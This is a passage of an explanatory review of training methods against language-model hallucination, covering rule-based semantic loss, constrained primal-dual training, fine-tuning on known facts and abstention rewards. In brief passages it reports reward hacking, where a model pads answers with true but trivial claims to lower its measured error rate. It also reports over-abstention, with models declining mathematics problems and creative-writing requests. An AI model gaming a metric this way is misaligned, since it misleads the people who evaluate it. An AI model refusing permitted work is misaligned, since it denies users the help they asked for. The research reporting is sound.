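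### Training a language model on rules

Calanzone and colleagues applied semantic loss to language models and called the resulting models LoCo-LMs, for "logically consistent". Their data came from BeliefBank, which contains simple statements marked true or false and 2,224 general if-then rules. They trained on statements about seven entities and tested on 12,636 statements about 85 entities. The number of outcomes to add up doubles with every statement in a rule, so a compiler first turns each rule into a compact circuit that gives the same total. Compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds.

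The first experiment used Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. Calanzone and colleagues compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts and with ConCoRD, which leaves the model unchanged and uses a solver program to flip answers that conflict. In the table, factuality is an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements the model accepts. Consistency is the share of rules that the model's answers satisfied, counting only rules whose "if" part it accepted. The "rule-linked facts" exclude facts that appear only as the conclusion of a rule.

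| Method | Training facts | Factuality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large, unchanged | none | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Macaw-Large with ConCoRD | none | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | rule-linked facts | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss | rule-linked facts | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | random 10% of all facts | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Semantic loss | random 10% of all facts | 0.89 | 0.93 |
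| Ordinary fine-tuning | random 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Semantic loss | random 75% of all facts | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The contrast between 0.03 and 0.96 exaggerates the benefit, because about 90% of the training statements were false and the ordinary fine-tuned model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. When the training facts included a random tenth of the whole set, ordinary fine-tuning was slightly more factual but slightly less consistent than semantic loss. As with the handwritten digits, the rules help most when labels are scarce.

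Llama 2 7B improved more clearly. Training on a combined rule covering both implication and negation raised its factuality from 0.27 to 0.75. Llama 2 70B, ten times the size, scored 0.47, and the 7B model scored 0.53 when its prompt included worked examples. The same training raised the newer Llama 3.1 8B from 0.45 to 0.73.

A version of Llama 2 7B trained on implication alone scored even higher, at 0.98 for both factuality and consistency with the rules, but it gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation only 1% of the time. A model that answers "yes" to everything would obey every if-then rule and fail every test of negation, so these scores may reflect a tendency to answer "yes" more than knowledge of animals. Training on the combined rule raised Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 52 to 62, although Calanzone and colleagues conclude that their training leaves fluency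 intact. Ordinary fine-tuning worsened perplexity more, to 117.

To test transfer to unseen entities, Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on properties of six broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", then asked it about 432 narrower kinds within those classes. Factuality rose from 0.21 to 0.72, compared with 0.47 for a prompt with examples, but consistency with rules read in reverse ("if it can't fly, it isn't a bird") fell from 0.84 to 0.59. The test included only properties that the narrower kind shares with its class, so it could not show whether the model also passed on properties that don't apply. Many everyday rules have exceptions, and a model that learns that albatrosses fly may wrongly infer that penguins do too.

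The beliefs in all these tests are answers to yes-or-no questions. The results do not show whether a model with consistent yes-or-no answers also writes fewer false sentences in longer free text, such as a biography or a legal memo.

### When the rule itself is wrong

The method also assumes that the rules are correct, and experts who can write them are expensive. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write the rules from plain-English descriptions, then used the rules to train classifiers on 18 tasks. The semantic loss was the same, but the classifiers chose from fixed sets of outputs rather than generating text.

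Correct rules made the classifiers much more consistent but hardly more accurate. On a task of predicting how people rank kinds of sushi, the share of predictions that formed a valid ranking rose from 6% to between 88% and 97%. A valid ranking can still be wrong, just as a consistent set of beliefs about albatrosses can be false. Across all tasks, the average F1 score rose by at most 0.02.

One rule made results worse because it was too strict. The small model Qwen3-8B wrote it for a visual puzzle, and it permitted only 2% of the outcomes that the correct rule permits, so it excluded most of the labels in the training data. Consistency, the share of predictions that satisfied the correct rule, fell from 66% to 43%, and F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.74. On a route-finding task, two models wrote rules that were too loose, permitting 1.75 times as many outcomes as they should have. Consistency still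 rose by 8 points in one case and 1 point in the other, but F1 in the second case fell from 0.78 to 0.62.

Semantic loss only discourages rule violations. Bortolotti and colleagues also tested a stricter design, an output layer that gives zero probability to anything the rule forbids. Predictions then always satisfy the rule, but the classifier can never give a correct answer that the rule wrongly excludes.

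### From a fixed weight to a limit

Developers usually add semantic loss to the training objective as an extra term with a fixed weight, which was 1 in these classifier experiments. They cannot tell from the weight how often the finished model will break the rule, so they have to train the model, measure the violations and try again with another weight. Behaviour may also change abruptly between one weight and the next. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), a small increase in the reward for abstaining cut coverage sharply, and further increases had little effect.

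A constrained method starts from the limit instead. Let L be the ordinary loss, g the measured amount of violation and ε the most that the developer will accept. The Lagrangian, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, combines them with a multiplier λ that cannot be negative:

Lagrangian = L + λ (g − ε)

Primal-dual training alternates between two updates. The "primal" one changes the model's weights θ to lower the Lagrangian, and the "dual" one changes the multiplier. With step sizes η and ρ,

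θ ← θ − η × gradient of (L + λg)

λ ← max(0, λ + ρ (g − ε))

Suppose the limit on wrong answers is 10% and ρ is 1. While the model gets 30% wrong, λ grows by 0.2 at each update, which increases the penalty on errors. At 12%, λ grows by only 0.02. At 8%, it shrinks by 0.02, so the ordinary loss has more influence on training. If the process settles, the error rate is either at the limit or below it with no penalty.

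*Safe RLHF* (2023) used these alternating updates to limit the average harmfulness of a chatbot's answers, as scored by a second model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) went back from an adaptive multiplier to a fixed penalty, which applies only when a batch's average harmfulness score exceeds the limit.

A multiplier cannot enforce a limit that the model is unable to meet. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports experiments on harmful answers in which the multiplier rose as the limit tightened, climbed steeply at a cost limit of −4.5, and had no workable value at −5. The same would happen with a limit on factual errors. If a model lacks 30% of the answers and must attempt every question, it cannot meet a 5% cap on wrong answers, and λ would grow until the penalty outweighed the ordinary loss.

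### A detector that must agree with itself

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, applied primal-dual training to a detector, a small model that reads a document and a claim and estimates the probability that the document supports the claim. Rewording the claim should not change the verdict. They produced paraphrases by machine translation into French and back, and set two constraints:

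- The verdicts on the original and the paraphrase must not diverge by more than ε₁. The measure is the average of the KL divergences in both directions, which is 0.27 for verdicts of 0.9 and 0.6.
- The cross-entropy loss on the paraphrase, judged against the correct label, must not exceed ε₂.

Each constraint has its own multiplier. The detector's F1 score, averaged over 11 datasets, was 79.7, compared with 77.3 when Lin and colleagues kept the multipliers fixed. FactCG, an earlier detector built on the same underlying model, scored 77.1, so adding the two constraints with fixed multipliers raised the score by only 0.2 points.

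Both limits, however, were zero. Neither measure can be negative, so g − ε was never below zero and the multipliers could only rise or stay the same. This made the method a penalty that grew during training, whereas a constraint can also ease off. F1 also varied with the translation language. It was 78.9 with Chinese and 78.4 with Spanish, so part of the lead over fixed weights may depend on using French.

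### Limits on averages, single examples and probabilities

A numerical limit has to apply to a specific quantity, and the obvious choice, an average, can hide the worst cases. For example, two medical chatbots that each answer 100 questions could have the same average harm score per answer, even if one of them gives a few answers that are far more harmful than any of the other's.

| | Chatbot A: 2 answers score 10, the rest 0 | Chatbot B: 10 answers score 2, the rest 0 |
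|---|---|---|
| Average score at most 0.5 | met (0.2) | met (0.2) |
| No answer above 3 | broken | met |
| At most 5% of answers above 1 | met (2%) | broken (10%) |

The second row of limits is pointwise, meaning it applies to each example individually. The last row is a chance constraint, which limits how often something bad happens, no matter how severe it is.

A limit on average error can also allow one large error within a single answer. *The Weakest Link* (2026) considers a model that learns to reason by imitating a stronger one, under a cap on its average deviation per step. If every other step is perfect, one step can deviate by the cap multiplied by the number of steps, which is 100 times the cap in a chain of 100 steps.

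In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) tested whether pointwise limits, which apply to each training example separately, reduce the worst violations. They gave each example its own multiplier, which rises only while that example breaks the limit. On a task of ranking search results, the average loss over the worst 5% of test examples was 105 with a fixed penalty, 120 with a limit on the average and 2.4 with pointwise limits. Tightening the average limit or raising the fixed penalty mainly improved the easier examples and left the worst ones nearly as bad.

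Pointwise limits are sensitive to outliers, because one mislabelled example can keep driving its multiplier higher. Hounie and colleagues therefore let training loosen the limit for an individual example, with a penalty that grows with the square of the loosening. In one test, a model chose between answering directly, asking a follow-up question, calling a software tool and saying that it lacked the right tool. The limits required a high enough probability for the right choice and a low enough one for each wrong choice. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with loosened limits had a hallucination rate near zero. However, the test was multiple-choice, and the limits applied to the probabilities of prepared answers, not to the hallucination rate itself, which they measured afterwards.

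A chance constraint is hard to train with because the number of violations changes in jumps, leaving no gradient to follow. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) replace the count with a ramp that is never lower than the count, so a model that meets the limit on the ramp also meets the real one. They used it to protect a chatbot's safe behaviour during further fine-tuning, allowing the loss to worsen by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of safety examples. Their method corrects a training step only if the step would break the limit, and makes the smallest correction that avoids this, without using a multiplier that builds up over time. The guarantee requires exact measurements, but training on small random batches provides only estimates, so they suggest adding a safety margin.

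For plain factual errors, an average constraint and a chance constraint are the same. Each answer counts as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it isn't, so the average is the wrong-answer rate. A model can meet a cap on that rate and still be wrong much more often on some topics than on others. For example, if nine in ten questions are about history and the rest are about drug doses, a model that errs on 1% of the history questions and 41% of the drug-dose questions has an overall error rate of 5%.

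A chance constraint can also be applied when the model answers, without any training. In *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026), the model answers the same question repeatedly and a checker marks each answer as valid or invalid. The system replies only if it can establish from these samples, with high confidence, that the error rate for that question is below the limit, and otherwise abstains. Under the paper's bound, certifying a 10% limit with 95% confidence takes about 300 consecutive error-free samples, and a 1% limit takes about 32,000. The system also needs a checker that recognises false answers, and a developer with a perfect checker could instead discard the answers it rejects.

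### Capping hallucination itself

No published study seems to have trained a text-only model under a cap on its hallucination rate. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, come closest, with models that answer questions about images. They were concerned that reinforcement learning may leave a model with errors that are fewer but harder for people to notice. For example, people can easily catch a model calling a cloudy sky clear, but they may miss it wrongly calling a boat wooden if the picture doesn't show the material well.

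Sixty-five volunteers judged statements about images, with five volunteers per statement and 20 seconds for each judgment. An error's weight is the share of volunteers who misjudged it, so an error that four out of five catch has a weight of 0.2, and errors that fewer people catch weigh more. The constraint caps the average weighted error. During reinforcement learning, every right answer earns the same reward, and a wrong answer is penalized in proportion to its weight and the current multiplier.

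The constraint raised accuracy on the hard-to-check questions by 6 to 10 points across three models compared with RL that rewarded accuracy alone, and overall accuracy also rose. The adaptive multiplier accounted for only part of the improvement. Compared with the better of two fixed weights, it added 1 to 4 points on the hard-to-check questions and slightly lowered overall accuracy for two of the three models.

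It is less clear that the cap held. In validation, a limit of 0.1 gave the best accuracy on hard-to-check questions, better than a limit of zero. On the test questions, however, the trained models' weighted error was between 0.11 and 0.15, always above that limit. Pushing the models towards the limit improved them, but this is weaker than enforcing it. The scoring also treats every answer as right or wrong, so an abstention would count as an error. The experiment therefore does not show how a cap would affect a model that may say "I don't know".

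Much of the difficulty lies in measuring the quantity to be limited. *LACONIC* (2026) uses primal-dual training to cap the average length of a model's answers, which a program can measure exactly. Hallucinations have to be detected by a checker, so training caps only the errors that the checker finds.

If RL penalizes the share of an answer's claims that are false, a model can also learn to lower that share by adding true but trivial claims. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes this failure. For example, an answer with 2 false claims out of 10 has an error rate of 20%. Adding 30 true but trivial claims lowers the rate to 5% without correcting either error.

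A model could meet any cap on wrong answers by always abstaining, unless training also sets a minimum for coverage or right answers. A summarisation experiment in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) paired limits in this way. It required every named person, place or organisation in a summary to occur in the source article, and required at least four such names. Without the minimum, a summary with no names would have passed. Even a summary that meets both requirements can attribute one person's words to another.

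## Does fine-tuning only on facts the model already knows reduce fabrication?

The remedies so far change the loss, but developers can also change the training examples. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that as a model learns new facts during SFT, it begins to give wrong answers to questions it could answer before. This suggests that fine-tuning only on facts the model already knows should reduce fabrication.

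### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Nobody can read a model's knowledge directly, so Gekhman and colleagues estimated it from answers. They asked the model each question using ten prompts, each with four worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled at random from the model's probabilities. They used the resulting 170 answers to sort each fact into one of four groups.

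| Group | Greedy answers | Random answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | all right | any | 24% |
| Maybe known | some right | any | 23% |
| Weakly known | none right | some right | 17% |
| Unknown | none right | none right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new test questions closely followed a straight-line formula:

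accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

If half of the training examples contain facts the model doesn't already know, a model that has learned only the known half should answer about 40.6% of the test questions correctly. Learning the unknown half as well should lower this to 36.4%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that did not appear in the training set.

Because the model learns unknown facts late, stopping early avoids most of the damage. Accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data). Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point, but a large difference after 50 epochs. A model trained only on unknown facts got 96% of the highly known test questions right at its early stopping point, but only 56% after 50 epochs. Gekhman and colleagues warn that early stopping may work less well when developers train on many tasks at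 once, since each task may have its own best stopping point.

However, training only on "highly known" facts, the ones the model is surest of, gave lower accuracy (40.5%) than training on "maybe known" facts (43.6%), mainly because the "maybe known" facts made the model better at recalling other facts it half knew.

Developers can also keep the questions whose answers the model doesn't know and replace those answers with "I don't know", a variant of the R-Tuning method. When Gekhman and colleagues did this with a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions, and right answers from 43% to about 36%.

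### How new facts damage old ones

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained it on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other highly known facts held out of training. Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first two epochs, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall like this when the training set contained only known facts.

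Self-distillation cut the loss to about 2 points. Distillation trains a model to imitate a teacher, and *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines self-distillation as the case in which the teacher is the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on the known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy as the teacher. They then trained on all 16,000 facts with this loss:

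loss = ordinary SFT loss + λ × τ² × average KL(teacher ‖ student)

The average is over the token positions in the training examples. The temperature τ divides both models' token scores before they become probabilities, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5 by default. With a larger λ, the model retained old facts better but learned new ones more slowly.

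Parameter freezing, a simpler remedy, leaves part of the model unchanged during training. Attention layers carry information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and hold much of the model's factual knowledge. The table compares the results at the end of training. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, was the best of several methods that limit how much the weights change rather than how much the output changes.

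| What training changed | New facts learned | Held-out known facts right |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts. This suits developers who want to change a model's style without changing its knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues state in an appendix that training the whole attention block is not enough to prevent forgetting, and that developers must update only one part of it. Their detailed results for the 1.5B model contradict this, since training the whole block worked as well as training any single part.

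Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 11 to 12 points below the known-facts-only result after ordinary SFT and 2 to 3 points below it with self-distillation. The drop under ordinary SFT was larger, at 18 to 19 points, for facts that these models only partly knew.

Real fine-tuning data seldom consists of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. They then tested it on 229 facts it had known well before this training. Final accuracy was 7.4 points below the best in any run with ordinary SFT, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. A judge model rated the fine-tuned model's answers better than reference answers 50.5% of the time after ordinary SFT, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training. The first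 two rates are within about the range of chance variation. The best accuracy came from ordinary SFT after its third epoch, so on this measure stopping there would have worked as well as either remedy.

Learning new facts might damage old ones because fine-tuning teaches a general habit of answering without knowledge, because the model runs out of capacity, or because the new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model about invented places and the countries they belong to. Some places had name-like labels such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the labels were name-like and by no more than 4 when they were random.

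If the damage came from a general habit of guessing or from limited capacity, it should have been similar in both cases. The damage also increased as the labels became more name-like. With 10,000 new facts, it was 2.1 points for random identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for partly name-like labels, and 10.3 for fully name-like ones. Even in the original model, the more name-like the labels were, the more their internal representations resembled those of real cities.

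Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that stores every fact in the same set of weights. To a first approximation, learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of "Greece" for Milan as well:

change in score = learning rate × effect of the new answer × overlap(Bergadena, Milan)

The overlap is the dot product of the two places' internal representations. Some wrong country is more likely to overtake "Italy" when there are more new facts and when their squared overlap with Milan is larger. A million random identifiers can therefore do less harm than 10,000 plausible names. The account predicts which facts are most at risk, but not how many the model will lose.

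The experiment counts only facts the model used to get right, so it does not rule out that fine-tuning also teaches a model to guess about things it never knew. Such guessing is closer to what people usually mean by fabrication.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the same number of new facts did less harm when the fine-tuning set also included some known facts of the same type. They invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a birth year, and taught the model about some of them through further pretraining before fine-tuning. When every fine-tuning example about one attribute was new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half. Accuracy on other attributes and on real-world questions fell less. After learning new facts, the model gave less weight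 to the person's name when answering, and the damage spread most to questions with similar wording. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the accuracy and the attention to names, and it takes less work than checking every example.

### Rewriting the training answers

A single answer in ordinary SFT data may contain many claims, some known to the model and some not. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) describes NOVA, a filter that removes unfamiliar examples entirely. Loss masking could instead keep the answer and exclude only its unknown words from the training loss. Several other methods rewrite the answer.

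*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) replaces human answers with the base model's own when a prompt asks for facts, and keeps the human answers for other prompts, such as requests for stories. The approach came from an unexpected result in a pilot study. Llama 2 7B wrote more accurate biographies when it could consult retrieved documents, with 55% of its claims correct compared with 39% without them. But fine-tuning the model on these more accurate biographies left it slightly less accurate (35.7%) than fine-tuning it on its own unaided ones (37.9%). In the main experiment, with Llama 2 70B, FLAME's version of supervised fine-tuning lowered false claims per biography from 26.8 to 19.5 and true claims from 21.1 to 19.9.

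Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, divide the human answer into claims, estimate the model's uncertainty about each claim from the probabilities it gives to the words, and remove roughly the most uncertain quarter. Unfamiliar facts did harm even though they trained Llama 3.1 8B for only three epochs, so early stopping does not fully protect against the problem. When they used all of a dataset rich in niche facts instead of a tenth of it, the share of true claims in biographies fell from 57% to 50%. With the filtered dataset, using more of it made the model more truthful, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the resulting answers less helpful.

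Wu and colleagues therefore proposed UNIT, which keeps the full answer and trains the model to append a list of its uncertain claims. The list was a poor guide to errors. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of false claims listed and the share of true claims left out) was between 50% and 55%, and random listing would score 50%.

Becker and colleagues compared FLAME and the uncertainty filter with two methods of their own. Evidence Rewrite has the base model write a long answer, checks each claim against Wikipedia and builds a new answer from the supported claims. Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and tests whether the base model can recall each claim:

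1. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, divides the answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as inferences from the prompt.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. GPT-5-mini marks each answer as entailing the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.
4. The claim counts as known if at least two questions receive an entailing answer and no more than two receive a contradicting one.
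5. GPT-5-mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with an abstention if too little is left.

Becker and colleagues applied each method to about 3,500 prompts and trained Qwen3 4B on the results. The probing cost about $44, classified 79% of the claims that needed stored knowledge as known, and turned 302 answers into abstentions.

### Fewer claims and more abstentions

Each trained model then wrote biographies of 500 people, and an automatic checker compared the claims with Wikipedia. The table's counts of unsupported claims are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

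| Training answers | Abstentions | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Uncertainty filter | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

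On FActScore, the headline measure, Recall Rewrite scores more than twice as high as ordinary SFT, partly because this study counts an abstention as 100% supported. FActScore averages the share of supported claims over all 500 people, so Recall Rewrite's 252 abstentions alone add 50.4 points to its score. The 248 biographies it wrote average about 52%, compared with about 34% for those from ordinary SFT.

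Even the share of supported claims overstates how much Recall Rewrite improves writing, because the model tends to abstain on people who are harder to write about. For the 248 people both models wrote about, ordinary SFT produced 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography (49% true), while Recall Rewrite produced 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims (56% true). The gain on these people is about 8 points rather than 20.

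Most of the abstentions were sensible. For 224 of the 252 people, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true. In a test on 500 more varied subjects, Recall Rewrite abstained 55 times, and in 8 of these cases at least 70% of the ordinary model's claims were true. In one of the 8, all 21 claims about Lovenox, a blood-thinning drug, were correct.

Recall Rewrite removed about 7,000 false claims from the biographies, but it also removed 2,500 true ones. The uncertainty filter removed about 2,900 false claims and only 18 true ones, which makes it better for a user who wants information as well as accuracy. FLAME did not help. Its training answers include the base model's own errors, and a 4B model probably makes more of them than the 70B model on which FLAME had succeeded.

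Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage seems to come from its abstention examples. Becker and colleagues also trained a version on the same rewritten answers but with 100 abstention examples instead of 302. It abstained on 66 people, and 43.9% of its claims were supported, a slightly smaller share than with the uncertainty filter.

The other training answers also matter. In another experiment, Becker and colleagues kept the 302 abstentions and varied the share of known claims in the other answers. When all of those claims were known, the model abstained on 214 people and 52% of its claims were supported. When half were known, it abstained on 13 people and 40% of its claims were supported. When none were known, it abstained on 4 people and 39% of its claims were supported. Examples of "I don't know" apparently have little effect when the other examples teach the model to state things it doesn't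 know. The answers with more unknown claims were also shorter, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

Some of the 302 abstentions were mistakes. In 114 cases the probing removed no more than a quarter of the claims that needed stored knowledge, and in 7 it removed nothing. One of those 7 prompts asked whether someone who had eaten no food that day had eaten any pizza. The trained model later declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them requests for creative writing.

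### False beliefs and facts still to learn

Matching the training answers to what a model knows does not correct its false beliefs. One human answer in the data correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. In all ten test answers, the base model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. Recall Rewrite therefore deleted the correct figure, leaving nothing in the new training answer to correct the false one. FLAME can make this worse by training the model on its own false beliefs. Evidence Rewrite avoids training on a false claim if Wikipedia contradicts it, but it doesn't teach the correct answer either.

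When developers need a model to learn new facts, such as a company's internal procedures, filtering out unfamiliar facts would remove the content they want to teach. Self-distillation is more useful here. In the version that *MixSD* (2026) presents, the model generates its own training text, sampling each token either with the new fact in its prompt or without it. Ordinary SFT then trains the model on this text, which conveys the fact in wording that the model already assigns a high probability.

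Ordinary SFT taught Qwen3 8B all of a set of invented facts, but lowered its average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge from 72.2 to 46.1. With an even mixture, the model learned 97% of the facts and scored 72.4. Qwen3 1.7B's average fell from 56.5 to 14.3 under ordinary SFT and to 40.3 with the mixture. These tests measure general ability, not how often the models fabricate. Becker and colleagues consider retrieval or further pretraining better than SFT for adding knowledge.

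Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues used a 70B model, and Dang and colleagues repeated their main experiments on models of up to 32B, but none of the studies tested a current frontier model. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta aligned the instruction-tuning data for its Llama 3 models with what the models had learned in pretraining, so at least one large developer has adopted the principle. A larger model knows more of the facts in any given dataset, so a filter should have less to remove. It is an open question whether the facts the larger model still doesn't know would do as much harm.

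## What happens when training penalises wrong answers and permits "I don't know"?

Fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know" teaches a model to abstain on questions that developers picked in advance. Reinforcement learning lets the model practise deciding when to abstain. If an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, guessing is rewarded, so the grader has to score wrong answers lower. The size of that gap determines how sure the model should be before it answers.

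Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's best answer has probability q of being right, answering earns on average

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is above zero only when

q > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With λ = 4.5, the threshold is 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. A guess with a 60% chance of being right would earn 0.6 − 4.5 × 0.4 = −1.2 points on average, so the model should withhold it. A developer who wants a 90% threshold can set λ to 9.

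If "I don't know" scores *a* instead of 0, the confidence threshold for answering becomes (λ + *a*)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, setting *a* to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, and setting it to −0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.25.

This calculation describes an ideal test-taker that knows q for every question. A real model has only a rough internal signal of how likely it is to be right, and training changes its weights in small steps, so the model may never learn the behaviour that would score best.

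### Fixed labels in R-Tuning

R-Tuning, a supervised method, replaces answers the model doesn't know with "I don't know". In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a version of it as a baseline for their RL method. They treated a question as unknown if none of 256 sampled answers was right.

Qwen 2.5 7B, answering without documents, gave wrong answers to an average of 61.4% of questions across four factual question sets before this training and 11.3% after it. Its right answers fell by more than half, from 22.7% to 9.8%. Abstention also extended to subjects outside the training data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained this way abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%, whereas it solved 83.0% without the training.

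### How TruthRL compares answers to the same question

TruthRL uses λ = 1 and a common RL algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). One round of training works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to the same question.
2. A language model acting as judge marks each response as right, wrong or an abstention.
3. A right answer receives +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0.
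4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the response's advantage.
5. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, subject to a KL penalty.

An abstention always earns 0, but its advantage depends on the rest of the group. The table shows this for groups of eight responses.

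| Right, wrong, abstained | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Advantage of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 4 | – | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| 4, 0, 4 | +1.0 | – | −1.0 |
| 2, 4, 2 | +1.5 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| 4, 2, 2 | +0.9 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

Training encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group and discourages it when the reverse is true. This applies the 50% threshold to each question separately, and the comparison is updated as the model changes.

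Wei and colleagues also tried a binary reward, which gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Under this reward, every response in the first group of the table would earn −1, so every advantage would be zero and training could not favour an abstention over an error.

They trained both versions on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions for retrieval systems, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives wrong and right answers as percentages of all questions, averaged over the four sets.

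| Model | Documents | Untrained (wrong / right) | R-Tuning | Binary reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | no | 61.4 / 22.7 | 11.3 / 9.8 | 70.6 / 28.6 | 12.9 / 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 53.1 / 32.1 | 33.5 / 19.9 | 63.3 / 36.7 | 20.5 / 31.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 46.5 / 38.6 | 35.6 / 37.7 | 50.1 / 47.9 | 14.6 / 37.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 54.1 / 37.7 | 48.8 / 40.1 | 47.7 / 52.2 | 18.8 / 44.4 |

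On CRAG with retrieved documents, TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. The binary reward produced more right answers (60.3%) but also more wrong ones (39.5%). Compared with TruthRL, it added more than five wrong answers for each extra right one.

Without documents, TruthRL still removed most of the errors, but Qwen's right answers also fell by about 4 per 100 questions, from 23. The abstentions were mostly on questions the models could not answer. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL version of Llama abstained on 84.5% and answered the other 15.5% incorrectly, while the binary version was wrong nearly every time.

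Changing the reward for abstaining moved the model in the direction that the threshold formula predicts:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for "I don't know" because it gives the best result on a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A user for whom a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good might choose 0.5.

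A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, had less to gain. Its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% after training, while its right answers stayed at about 51%.

The method also depends heavily on the judge. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a simple rule-based checker, Llama abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. A strict checker probably marks many correct answers wrong because they are worded differently from the reference answer, so the model often loses points for answering even when its answer is right.

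### How a model stops answering

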